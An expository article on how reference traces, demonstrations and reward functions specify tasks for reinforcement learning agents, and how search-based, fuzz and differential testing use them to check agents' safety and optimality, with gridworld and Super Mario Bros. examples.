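# Reference traces and demonstrations as task specifications for reinforcement learning agents

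## Tasks, traces and reward functions

A reference trace is the record of a run that completes a task, which people who build or test learning agents use as a standard for other runs. It might record a person steering a robot to a door, a search program finishing a level of a video game, or a series of commands that repairs a broken server. A trace given to an agent to learn from is also a demonstration. Reference traces are one way to specify a task, which means defining which behaviour is acceptable, or better than other behaviour. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, more often uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The agent is then trained to find behaviour that collects the largest total.

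### States, actions and runs

Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

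A delivery robot moves on a grid five cells wide and four high. It starts at the left end of the bottom row with a parcel, and the customer's door is at the right end. A flower bed fills the cell halfway between them. There is a pond in the top row, and the other cells are paved.

```
row 4    .  .  P  .  .
row 3    *  *  *  *  *        S start       D door
row 2    *  .  .  .  *        F flower bed  P pond
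row 1    S  .  F  .  D        * cells on the slow trace
```

The state is the robot's cell, and each of the four actions moves it one cell up, down, left or right. Moves always succeed here, but on ice the transition probabilities might be 0.9 for a successful move and 0.1 for staying in place. The reward is −1 for every move, with +20 for reaching the door and −50 for falling into the pond.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot needs an action for 18 of the 20 cells, since a run ends at the door or in the pond. A trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the record of one run in order: the starting state, then for each step the action, the reward if someone recorded it, and the state that followed. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper about testing agents that play Super Mario Bros., divides the states that end a run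 into goal states, such as the door, where the agent has accomplished the task, and unsafe states, such as the pond, which the agent should never have entered.

The return of a run of $n$ steps is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less unless $\gamma = 1$, in which case the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

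Suppose the robot's owner once drove it by remote control and recorded the run. The robot delivered the parcel by going up two cells, right four and down two, which took eight moves and gave a return of 20 − 8 = 12. The route was slow, and nobody wrote down why the owner chose it. The recording still qualifies as a reference trace, because *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* requires such a trace to perform the task, but "not necessarily in the optimal way". It supplies an action for eight of the 18 cells.

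### Why a learned agent is hard to judge

Testing any program requires a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle is easy to write for a program that squares numbers. The test oracle problem arises when a tester can run the system on many inputs but has no dependable way to decide whether it behaved correctly.

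This problem is severe for learned agents. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the behaviour with the highest possible return is usually unknown or too hard to compute, so a tester has no expected output to compare with the agent's run. Asking experts to judge each run takes too long. Even the small grid allows $4^{18}$ fixed policies, nearly 69 billion. A path-finding algorithm solves the grid at once without listing them, but it needs a map, and most training environments have too many states to map or dynamics that nobody has written down.

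In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) treat the record of a language-model agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations as its trace. They note that one request can lead to different runs that are all acceptable, and they list what makes a trace acceptable among the open problems.

Testers who don't know the right output can still check part of an agent's behavior. One method is metamorphic testing, which *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, supports. The tester checks a relation that should hold between two runs. For example, if the garden is mirrored left to right, the robot should need the same number of moves. Such relations are necessary for correctness but don't guarantee it, because a robot that drives into the pond in both gardens can also satisfy this one.

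A reference trace is another partial answer. Barr and colleagues judge oracles against an imagined "ground truth" oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is truly correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is truly correct. An oracle that accepts only exact copies of the slow trace is sound, provided the owner was content with that run, but far from complete, because it rejects every other good route. An oracle that accepts any run ending at the door is complete but not sound if the owner cares about the flowers.

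### Four readings of the slow trace

Suppose a trained agent drives straight along the bottom row, delivering the parcel in four moves and flattening the flowers. Whether it did well depends on how we interpret the slow trace.

The most modest reading treats the trace as proof that the task can be done, and as one acceptable way to do it. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a test case only if at least one policy has passed it, since failure on an impossible test is no evidence about the agent. Benchmarks for language-model agents store a reference solution for the same reason. *ContractBench* (2026) runs the reference solution for each of its 33 tasks under ten random seeds and requires all 330 runs to pass the task's checker. This also shows that the checker accepts the behaviour its designers intended. *SkillsBench* (2026) also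 admits a task only after its stored solution passes. This reading allows other routes, so the flower-bed agent passes if the checker looks only for a delivered parcel.

However, the source of a checker affects what it checks. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, compares the computer's files before and after the reference solution runs, and writes tests to match the result. In the garden, the slow trace changes only the positions of the robot and the parcel, so a checker built only from that difference would not test whether the flowers were intact.

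Someone else may treat the trace as a level of performance to reach. The standard is then eight moves, or a return of 12, and the route doesn't matter. The flower-bed agent scores 16, so it beats the reference. *OR-License* (2026) scores language-model agents this way on planning and optimisation problems. A score of 1 means the agent's solution is as good as the expert's, and a score above 1 means it is better. The reference level may be far from the best possible, so *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of 20 games, labels each game's reference score as "exact" if a proof or an oracle supports it, "partial" if it is a proved value without a full proof of optimality, and "estimated" if it comes from a search or a score cap.

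He et al. set the reward level an agent should reach by training a rival agent on records of its runs. They start both agents from the same state and report a fault whenever the rival collects more reward. This found an average of 2,518 faults per task across five simulated control tasks. Each fault is solid evidence, because the better run exists and anyone can replay it. They also take a rival that never wins as confirmation that the tested agent is near-optimal. That evidence is much weaker, because a rival that learned only from the agent's own runs may well share its blind spots.

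A stricter person treats the trace as a path the agent must follow. The flower-bed agent then fails on its first move, because it goes right where the owner went up. A considerate agent that goes round the bed along row 2 and delivers in six moves also fails. This strictness looks pedantic in a garden, but in some settings the route is part of the job. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and instructions in words, finds that goal-based checks are well suited to judging whether a task succeeded but help little in judging how the robot carried it out. Similarly, Huo and colleagues want automated tests of an agent's sequence of tool calls because many failures show up only there. Requiring the agent to copy a whole path is the bluntest way to address that concern, since it also enforces whatever was accidental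 in the original run.

In the last reading, the trace is evidence about a goal that the owner never stated. For example, the owner may have gone the long way to spare the flowers. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) formalizes this kind of inference for robot motion. It assumes that the observer knows what the demonstrator is minimizing, here the number of moves, and that the demonstrator took the shortest route the rules allowed. Every shorter route must then break some rule the observer hasn't been told.

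In the slow trace, the owner did not take the available four-move route, so by this argument at least one of the three cells between start and door is off limits. That is consistent with the flower bed. But the owner did not take any six-move route either, including the one that goes up one cell, along row 2 and down again. By the same logic, at least one of the three middle cells of row 2 must also be off limits, yet those cells are ordinary paving. The second conclusion is wrong because the method attributes the owner's slowness to a rule.

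Chou and colleagues allow for this with a tolerance $\delta$, which lets the demonstration be up to $1+\delta$ times as long as the shortest allowed route. Only routes shorter than $8/(1+\delta)$ moves are then certain to break a rule. With $\delta = 1/3$ the limit is six moves, which rules out the bottom row but not row 2. With $\delta = 1$ the limit is four moves, and no route to the door is shorter than that, so none is ruled out. Whether the flower-bed agent fails therefore depends on how efficiently the owner drove, which the trace doesn't record.

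Chou and colleagues used four optimal demonstrations to infer the shape of a hidden forbidden area in a five-by-five test grid. Knowing only that the visited cells were safe left 256 possible shapes. Adding the more efficient routes that the demonstrators had passed up reduced these to three, which no demonstration could distinguish. Work of this kind has since grown into a field called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews it. The related, better-known field of inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

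### What a reward function adds

A reward function removes the need to choose among these readings, because the better of two runs from the same start is the one with the higher return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) states this as a definition and extends it to uncertain outcomes by comparing average returns. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks below always arriving safely and above staying parked.

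The robot's reward function ranks every run in the garden the same way. The last column below shows the returns if its designer adds a penalty of 5 for driving over the flowers.

| Run | Moves | Return | Return with flower charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the flower bed | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| Round the bed by row 2 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| The slow trace | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Straight into the pond | 5 | −55 | −55 |

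Without the penalty, the run across the flowers ranks first. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes this kind of omission among its checks for faulty reward functions. If a designer leaves out an outcome that people care about, the reward function gives that outcome no weight. A penalty of 3 is too small, because the flower-bed run still returns 13 and ranks above the slow trace.

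*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an early collection of small test environments, includes a puzzle with the same gap. The agent earns reward for reaching a goal, but a box blocks its way. The designers want it to take a longer path that pushes the box somewhere it can be moved back from, but the reward function has no term for the box. They score the agent with a separate performance function, which subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up stuck in a corner.

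A full ranking of behaviours contains more information than a goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. The instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish between walking into the fire and standing at the start forever. They propose describing a task as a set of acceptable policies, or as a partial ordering of policies or of traces, but prove that each type includes tasks that no standard reward function can express.

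In those terms, the slow trace marks one run as acceptable and doesn't rank the others. The owner may well prefer the six-move route to the one across the flowers, and would surely prefer either to losing the robot in the pond, but the trace records neither preference.

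## Finding a reference trace by search and testing safety along it

The owner of the delivery robot produced a reference trace by driving the robot. When nobody has recorded a successful run, a program can search for one. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* describes such a search and uses its failed branches to test how safely a trained agent behaves. The program only has to be able to try actions and detect whether the run has reached the goal, ended in an unsafe state or neither, so it needs no map of the environment.

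### Searching for a run that works

Depth-first search follows one sequence of actions as far as it can before trying another. In each new state, the program takes the first action on its list. If it reaches an unsafe state, it returns to the previous state and tries the next action. Once it has tried every action in a state without success, it marks that state as explored and backs up another step. It keeps a list of visited states to avoid loops. The search stops at the first goal state. Deleting the abandoned branches leaves a single path from start to goal, which is the reference trace.

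The paper's example has two actions, *a* and *b*, and eleven states, numbered in the order the search visits them. Action *a* leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$. The search then visits and abandons $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ and $s_5$. Back at $s_1$, action *b* leads to $s_6$, from which *a* leads to $s_7$. The search visits and abandons $s_8$ and $s_9$, then returns to $s_7$, where *b* leads to the goal, $s_{10}$. The reference trace therefore visits $s_0, s_1, s_6, s_7, s_{10}$.

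The method takes $s_1$ and $s_7$ as boundary states because the search had to back up to them. A state is bad if every policy from it is certain to end in an unsafe state. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. A car approaching a cliff is in a boundary state while its brakes can still stop it, and in a bad state once they can't. Neither $s_1$ nor $s_7$ is bad, because the search found a safe path from each, as the rest of the reference trace shows.

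The search does not find every boundary state on its path. Suppose it explores the garden from the previous section, trying up first, then right, down and left, and skipping moves off the grid. It goes up to the top row, turns right and enters the pond. It then backs up one cell, goes down instead, and reaches the door in 12 moves.

```
row 4    *  B  P  b  *        B boundary state the search marks
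row 3    *  *  b  *  *        b boundary states it misses
row 2    *  .  .  .  *        * other cells on the path
row 1    S  .  F  .  D        P pond   F flower bed
```

Three cells on this path touch the pond, and all three are boundary states, since one wrong move from any of them ends the run in the water. The search marks only the cell to the left of the pond. At the cell below the pond, it records no failed branch because it has already visited the pond and doesn't enter it again. At the cell to the right, it finds a successful move before trying left. The published procedure marks a state only if the search abandoned a new branch there before finding the one that worked, so the order of the actions affects which boundary states it finds.

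The search can also mark a harmless state as a boundary state. At a dead end in a maze, the search backs up because it has already visited every neighbouring cell, and the junction before the dead end then counts as a boundary state.

### How often to repeat each action

On ice, a move might leave the robot in place one time in ten, and a search that tried each action once could easily miss that outcome. The method therefore repeats every action in every state it visits. If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $1-c$, where $c$ is the confidence the tester wants, gives

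$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

The tester sets $p$ to the smallest transition probability in the environment. With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, the formula gives 21.9, so the search needs 22 repetitions.

This many repetitions reveal any given possible next state with probability at least $c$. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* claims the same bound for revealing all of them, but that probability can be lower. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, each has a 90% chance of appearing in 22 tries, but the chance that all ten appear is only about 30%. A simple correction is to divide $1-c$ by the number of possible outcomes, which raises the requirement in this example to 44 repetitions. The tester also has to guess $p$ if nobody knows the environment's transition probabilities, which is the usual reason for searching by trial.

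Randomness also makes boundary states harder to interpret. A state is bad only if disaster is certain under every policy, so a state from which the best policy survives one time in ten can still be a boundary state. An agent that fails 90% of its tests there may be doing as well as any agent could.

### Three sets of safety tests

Each test replays the opening actions of the reference trace and then lets the agent choose its own actions, so the agent takes over in a situation that can arise in a real run. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, criticise many other tests for tampering with the agent's states, which often produces situations that could never occur.

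The simplest test suite has one test for each boundary state, which hands control to the agent at that state. An interval suite adds tests that hand over control up to a chosen number of steps earlier or later along the reference trace. This follows the software-testing practice of checking values just to either side of a limit as well as the limit itself. An action-coverage suite stops the replay $k$ steps before a boundary state and then forces every possible sequence of $k$ actions before the agent takes over. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions, it needs $|\mathcal{A}|^k$ tests for each boundary state.

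Applied to the example with eleven states, the suites look like this:

| Suite | Forced actions | Where the agent takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary states | *a* | $s_1$ |
| | *a, b, a* | $s_7$ |
| Intervals of one step | none | $s_0$ |
| | *a* | $s_1$ |
| | *a, b* | $s_6$ |
| | *a, b, a* | $s_7$ |
| Action coverage before $s_7$, $k = 2$ | *a*, then *b, a* | $s_7$ |
| | *a*, then *b, b* | a state the search never tried |
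| | *a*, then *a, a* or *a, b* | beyond $s_2$, which the search abandoned |

The interval suite would also include $s_{10}$, but the run has already ended at that state. The method treats a test as invalid if the replay keeps ending the run before the agent can act.

A test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps, and passes otherwise. The limit has to be well above the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state, or the test will end before the agent has had time to reach one. The tester runs each test several times and reports the share of runs that fail. The test doesn't measure progress on the task, so a robot that parks beside the pond and never delivers anything passes.

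In the boundary and interval tests, the remainder of the reference trace proves that the agent could have avoided failure. Action-coverage tests don't have this guarantee, because if the search correctly abandoned $s_2$, an agent that takes over beyond it will fail whatever it does.

### Results in Super Mario Bros.

The researchers tried the method on agents from a public programming tutorial, which learn to play Super Mario Bros. from screen images. They trained three versions on the first level for 80,000 attempts each. One had only two actions, running fast to the right and jumping to the right. The "basic" version could also run slowly to the right or left. The version with the largest action set could not run left, but could press up and down. The search for the reference trace used only the two actions in the smallest set and took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several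 days on a computing cluster.

The researchers ran each test ten times and gave the agent 40 steps after the handover. On the boundary-state suite, the agent with the largest action set lost a life in about 38% of runs and the two-action agent in 10%. Every suite exposed failures in every agent. The agent with the largest action set had the least trouble at the early boundary states, which agents explore most. Interval tests of this agent also exposed failures at the third and fourth boundary states that the simpler suite had missed.

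Agents trained on the second level did considerably worse. That level has more boundary states, and even the two-action agent, again the safest, failed nearly every time at several of them.

All three agents could perform the two actions that the search used, so each had a known escape from every boundary state in the first level. The failures are therefore good evidence of poor decisions. However, 38% is not an estimate of how often the agent dies in ordinary play, because the replay may take it to places it would never reach by itself. The researchers hold that a safe agent should avoid violations in every situation it faces. That standard is reasonable for a car, which other drivers can force into awkward positions, but it is harsher on an agent playing alone in a fixed level, where its own earlier choices largely determine the situations it faces.

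Ten repetitions are also too few to catch failures reliably. If an agent fails a test 10% of the time, ten runs will show no failure about 35% of the time. In one such case in the paper's appendix, the boundary-state suite found failures at one state, but a larger suite containing the same test found none.

### What tests along one path miss

Boundary and interval tests never leave the reference trace, and action-coverage tests leave it by only a few steps. If the search finds a route over the rooftops, the tests may reveal little about how the agent copes with the enemies on the ground. Zolfagharian and colleagues raise this objection, and add that a suitable trace may be hard to find and that trying every action at every state requires a lot of computation when there are many actions. The Mario experiments support the last point. On the second level, the action-coverage suite with $k =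 2$ did not finish in time for the paper's submission when the researchers ran it on the agent with the largest action set. Zolfagharian and colleagues seem mistaken, however, in saying that the method applies only to agents that choose their actions at random, because its definitions use deterministic policies and nothing in the test procedure requires random choices.

Searching with only two actions was fast, but it affected which states were marked as boundary states. A player who can only run and jump to the right may be unable to escape a state that is easy to escape by slowing down or turning back. For the agents with more actions, some of the marked boundary states may therefore not border on inescapable states, which would make the tests there easier than they look, though still fair. The more worrying error is that extra actions add ways to die that the search never tried, so the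 agent with the largest action set may face dangers along the same path that no boundary state marks.

The method also depends on the tester to define which states are unsafe. If the definition covers only the pond, an agent that flattens the flowers on every delivery passes all the tests. Searching for a reference trace cannot correct this omission, because the search uses the same definition to decide when to backtrack.

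Even within that definition, passing tests prove little about states that nobody tested. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the 2022 method, make this criticism of search-based testing and fuzzing in general in *Test Where Decisions Matter*. Their alternative requires a full model of the environment, including its transition probabilities. For each state, it calculates how much the choice of action can change the best achievable chance of staying safe. It checks the agent's decisions where this difference is largest, holds those decisions fixed in the model, and recalculates.

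In the garden, the choice of action affects safety only in the three cells next to the pond, so the tester checks what the agent does in each. If it never turns into the water, these three checks prove that it will stay out of the pond from every starting cell. If it turns into the water from the cell below the pond, that cell becomes as dangerous as the pond, and the tester next checks the cells that lead to it. The owner's slow trace passes through only one of the three cells, so tests along it could not give the same proof. But the proof holds only if the map is accurate, and most training environments come without a map.

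### Tests that do not start from a solved run

Many testing methods search directly for situations where the agent fails, without using a reference trace. They usually vary the starting conditions, such as a car's speed or a road's shape, and then let the agent act from the beginning. This works better for tasks with many possible starting conditions than for a fixed game level, where most of the danger comes partway through.

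Such methods need a way to choose which starting states to test. Low reward is a common guide, but it can fail with well-trained agents. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which runs nearly failed. The paper's method uses knowledge of the task instead. A pole that starts with a higher velocity is harder to balance, so the method tests those starts first. It then spreads further tests evenly over the remaining possibilities, because agents sometimes pass a hard test and fail an easier one. The method required less than half the testing effort of random testing.

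*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tester's judgement with a prediction learned from the agent's training records. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how a run will unfold, including the agent's actions and when the run will end. Given a new starting configuration, the model generates several predicted runs and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. The real simulator then runs only the configurations with the highest estimates.

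The researchers tested agents that park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and drive a small car around a track. Every method could propose 50 configurations for each agent, and a failure counted as new only if it was not in the training log. Groups of ten DreamTest models, each with its best search algorithm, found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found 0.5 in parking.

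Imagining the run helped most when failure develops over time. When Xu and colleagues removed that step in the driving task, the model's score for ranking failures above passes fell from 0.393 to 0.177. Random ordering would score about 0.115. The score barely changed for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

Training records are imperfect evidence about the finished agent because they describe earlier versions of it, which may have failed where the finished agent succeeds. When the researchers reran most of the configurations in the parking log with the final agent, 71 of the 132 recorded failures became passes and 20 passes became failures. Starting from recorded failures can also keep the search close to what the tester already knows. In the driving task, one algorithm that started this way produced an average of 36.8 failures per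 run, of which 33 were exact repeats.

DreamTest counts new failures without requiring proof that any agent could have passed the test. A reference trace provides that proof for the states along it, but for other states testers have to get it from other agents. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares five published methods with random testing, and counts a failure only if a second, independently trained policy completes the same task from the same start. Under this rule, random testing did better than many of the published methods on simple tasks, while guided search mattered more in complex ones such as city driving. A new method that has been shown to beat only other elaborate methods may therefore be no better than random testing.

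Betten and colleagues keep a test only if some policy has passed it, which proves that it can be passed, and they measured how many failures lack this proof. They trained more than 100 policies for each of four small arcade games and used 15 of them to select tests. A test's difficulty is the share of the 15 that fail it, or zero if all of them fail. They also group tests by how the policies behave and keep the hardest in each group, so that the suite doesn't fill up with variants of one problem.

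They applied this filter to failures that a standard fuzzing program had found by attacking a single policy. Other policies confirmed about 89% of these failures as avoidable in a submarine game, but only 38% in a version of Space Invaders. Twenty policies that had played no part in choosing the filtered suites failed on them more often than on suites chosen with a single policy, by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points. The filtered suites can also be reused to test later agents, unlike tests built around one agent's mistakes.

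Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the unconfirmed cases are impossible. Others may be solvable but too hard for all 15 policies, which came from the same training algorithm and could share its weaknesses. The filter discards these hard cases along with the impossible ones, although the hard cases would be the most informative tests. A depth-first search from each discarded state could recover some of them by finding a run that survives. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) also use successful runs to train and repair the agent.

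## Using traces as a performance baseline

A robot can pass every safety test in the previous section without delivering anything. Its return would reflect this failure, but returns are hard to interpret when nobody knows the highest one possible. A reference trace gives the tester a return to compare against. If the slow trace earns 12 and an agent earns 10 from the same start, the agent could have done better by copying the trace.

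The difference is a lower bound on the agent's suboptimality gap, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's own. Here the difference is 2, but the gap is 6, because the best possible run, across the flower bed, earns 16. A mediocre trace can therefore prove that an agent is underperforming, though the difference may understate the gap.

An agent that beats the trace may still have room to improve. One better run is enough to show that it does, but showing that it doesn't requires proving that no possible run is better. Few training environments are simple enough for such a proof, but the garden is. The door is four cells from the start and each move covers one cell, so no run can take fewer than four moves.

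When outcomes depend on chance, a single better run may be lucky, so the tester has to compare averages. A replayed trace is at a disadvantage in these tasks because it is a fixed list of actions that can't respond to events, so an agent that still does worse on average is performing badly.

Sometimes the better run comes from the agent itself. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, call a decision non-optimal if a more efficient run would also complete the task. They look for such a run by changing the task in ways that should never make it easier. In one example, a simulated household robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when they added an intermediate goal. The second run also ends at the toilet, so it proves the first was wasteful, but it doesn't show whether 113 steps is close to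 the minimum.

### Breeding variants of the reference trace

A single trace covers only one path, and a slow trace sets a low standard. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses the trace found by its depth-first search as a seed to generate many others, which it calls fuzz traces. The name comes from fuzzing, which tests a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs.

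The method is a genetic algorithm. The first population contains only the reference trace, stripped down to its actions. Each generation then produces a fixed number of offspring in one of two ways:

- Mutation inserts, removes, changes or appends a block of actions in one parent. After each edit the program stops with a set probability, and otherwise edits again.
- Crossover cuts two parents at the same randomly chosen step and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other.

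The program runs each offspring and gives it a fitness score. Fitter traces are more likely to become parents of the next generation. With the weights from the Mario experiments, the score is

$$F = 2C + 1.5P + (1 - N).$$

$C$ is the number of states the trace visits that no earlier generation had visited, $P$ is its total positive reward, and $N$ is the size of its total penalty. The program divides each by the largest value in the current generation, so all three lie between 0 and 1. (The paper's printed formula for $C$ has the set difference the wrong way round, and would count old states that the trace missed. Its description in words asks for new ones.)

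Suppose the first generation in the garden consists of three mutations of the slow trace, which goes up two cells, right four and down two.

| Mutation | Result | New cells | $P$ | $N$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first move | Door in 6 moves, by row 2 | 3 | 1 | 6/55 | 4.39 |
| Remove the first two moves | Door in 4 moves, across the flowers | 3 | 1 | 4/55 | 4.43 |
| Change the third move to "up" | Pond after 5 moves | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

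Two small deletions are enough to find the shortest route. The trace that ends in the pond still has about an 18% chance of being picked as a parent, because it explored as many new cells as the others. The researchers intended this because they wanted variety as well as high returns.

The program keeps the fittest trace of each generation for testing. That trace need not complete the task, so in a long level the baseline can include a run that explores new ground and then dies.

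### Letting the agent take over partway

The simplest approach runs the agent from the start and compares its average reward with that of the fuzz traces. Robust performance testing gives the agent control partway through a run, as the safety tests do, but after the opening of a randomly chosen fuzz trace. From there, the tester finishes the run several times with the agent and several times with the rest of the trace, counting the reward from the shared opening in both totals. The tester repeats this with other traces, averages the results, and then moves on to longer openings until too few traces are long enough.

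Imagine an agent that has only ever learned the bottom row. On the bottom row it drives right. Anywhere else it first drives to the left-hand edge, then down to the start, and then along the row it knows. Testing it against the slow trace gives these returns:

| Moves replayed | Agent's further moves | Agent's return | Trace's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
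| 6 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

The agent easily beats the trace when both begin from the start. After six replayed moves, the agent is two cells above the door but takes ten moves to reach it. Testing only from the start would not have revealed this.

The example also shows why a poor trace can be a better standard than its total suggests. The slow trace wastes moves only at the beginning and takes the shortest possible route from its third move on, so an agent that takes over at that point must also take a shortest route to match it.

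In a dangerous environment, a long opening replay carries the agent past hazards it might not have survived. The reward from the replay, which both totals share, also makes up more of each. If an agent matches the baseline only when it takes over near the end of a level, that is weak evidence of its ability.

### Results in Super Mario Bros.

For each agent's set of actions, the researchers bred 50 generations of 50 traces, which took a few hours on a laptop. They lengthened the opening by 20 actions at a time.

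After 20,000 training attempts, no agent came close to matching the fuzz traces. After 80,000, only the two-action agent beat them from the early handover points. The "basic" agent, which can also run left, had hardly improved. The researchers suggest that being able to run left makes the game harder to learn because it adds many more situations. On the second level, even the agents with 80,000 attempts reached the baseline only very late.

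The agents did poorly, given that the baseline was a fixed list of button presses derived from a run that a simple search had found in minutes. The two-action agent's success is harder to interpret, because it beat the average of the fuzz traces, which is a lower standard than the best of them, and nobody knows how much reward the level allows.

Agents that earned more reward tended to fail less often in safety tests. Across all the agents at four stages of training, the correlation between average reward and failure rate was −0.7, which accounts for only about half of the variation. Part of the correlation is built in, because losing a life deducts 25 points and ends the run, which directly reduces the reward.

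The exceptions matter more to a tester who hopes to use reward instead of safety testing. Among the agents with 20,000 attempts, the "basic" agent was the safest and earned the least reward. This may be because it made little progress and so met fewer dangers, since the safety test passes anything that survives 40 steps. Among the agents with 80,000 attempts, the two-action agent was the safest and earned the most.

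### A rival trained on the agent's own records

Fuzz traces are fixed in advance and all begin from the same state, whereas the rival that He and colleagues train on an agent's own records can act from any starting state. Their method, DELTA, is a form of differential testing. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes differential testing as running the same inputs through two or more independent systems and comparing the outputs. A disagreement reveals an error in one of the systems even if the tester doesn't know the right answer.

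DELTA first runs an existing safety tester, CureFuzz, on the agent for two hours and records every run. It then trains a "challenger" on these records alone, without any new contact with the environment. Finally it spends two hours altering starting states and running both agents from each one. It reports an optimality issue whenever

$$R(\text{challenger}) > R(\text{agent}) + \delta,$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a run and $\delta$ is a margin that the tester chooses. The experiments used $\delta = 0$, so a win by any amount counted.

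A challenger trained only on the agent's own recorded runs can still beat the agent. One run may begin well and end badly while another does the reverse, and the challenger can learn to combine the good parts. It can also win from some starting states without being better on average. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing a jointed pendulum up to a target height, the best challengers averaged −84.2 against the agent's −81.3, yet they beat the agent from thousands of starting states.

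The average of 2,518 issues per environment hides a wide range:

| Environment | Task | Issues | Distinct issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | Rock a weak car up a hill | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | Swing up a jointed pendulum | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | Hop forward on one leg | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | Walk on two legs | 1,543 | 1,508 |

The last column shows how many cells contain at least one issue when the possible starting states are divided into a grid. In MountainCar, thousands of reports fall into just 58 cells, and when the researchers grouped the agent's runs by behaviour, they found only three or four patterns. The headline average is a poor measure of how many different faults an agent has.

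DELTA found on average 50.2% more issues than the best competing method in each environment. The competitors were three safety testers, including CureFuzz. He and colleagues gave every method the same challenger, so the figure measures how well DELTA picks starting states, not the benefit of having a challenger.

These five environments are deterministic. With random wind added to Hopper, DELTA runs each agent five times per starting state and reports an issue only if a statistical test favours the challenger at the 5% level. It found 88 issues. Some may be false alarms, since the test has up to a 5% chance of producing one at each starting state where the two agents are equally good.

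### What an unbeaten agent proves

The claim that an unbeaten agent is near-optimal conflicts with He and colleagues' own discussion of the method's limits, where they call the number of reported issues a lower bound.

Their results for Walker2D show how large the error could be. The original agent averaged 3,926 and the challenger 4,004. After the researchers trained the original agent further on the runs in which the challenger had won, it averaged 4,399. An agent that only matched the challenger's average would have scored 9% below that.

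The records may also have gaps. Kang and colleagues gave CureFuzz and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks, and CureFuzz found fewer distinct crashes on all three. In MountainCar, CureFuzz found 1,045 and random testing found 5,731. CureFuzz did, however, trigger crashes under the widest range of conditions in the driving task. Different testers caused crashes from starting states that hardly overlapped, which suggests that any one tester's records leave out many of the states that lead to crashes. He and colleagues reply that developers should use DELTA only once they are satisfied with their safety testing, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled how long such testing should run.

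A tester has to know the optimum to measure an agent's distance from it. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) first choose a policy and its costs, then construct an environment in which that policy is provably optimal. The learning algorithms train without seeing it.

They compared five standard algorithms in this way. On a set of vehicle tasks with delayed controls, PPO came close to the optimum and the other four stayed far from it. A tester who had compared only those four could have picked the best of them but couldn't have known how far it was from the optimum. This method works only in specially built environments, so it can show that an algorithm tends to fall short, but it can't grade an agent that plays Super Mario Bros.

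### Reward as the yardstick

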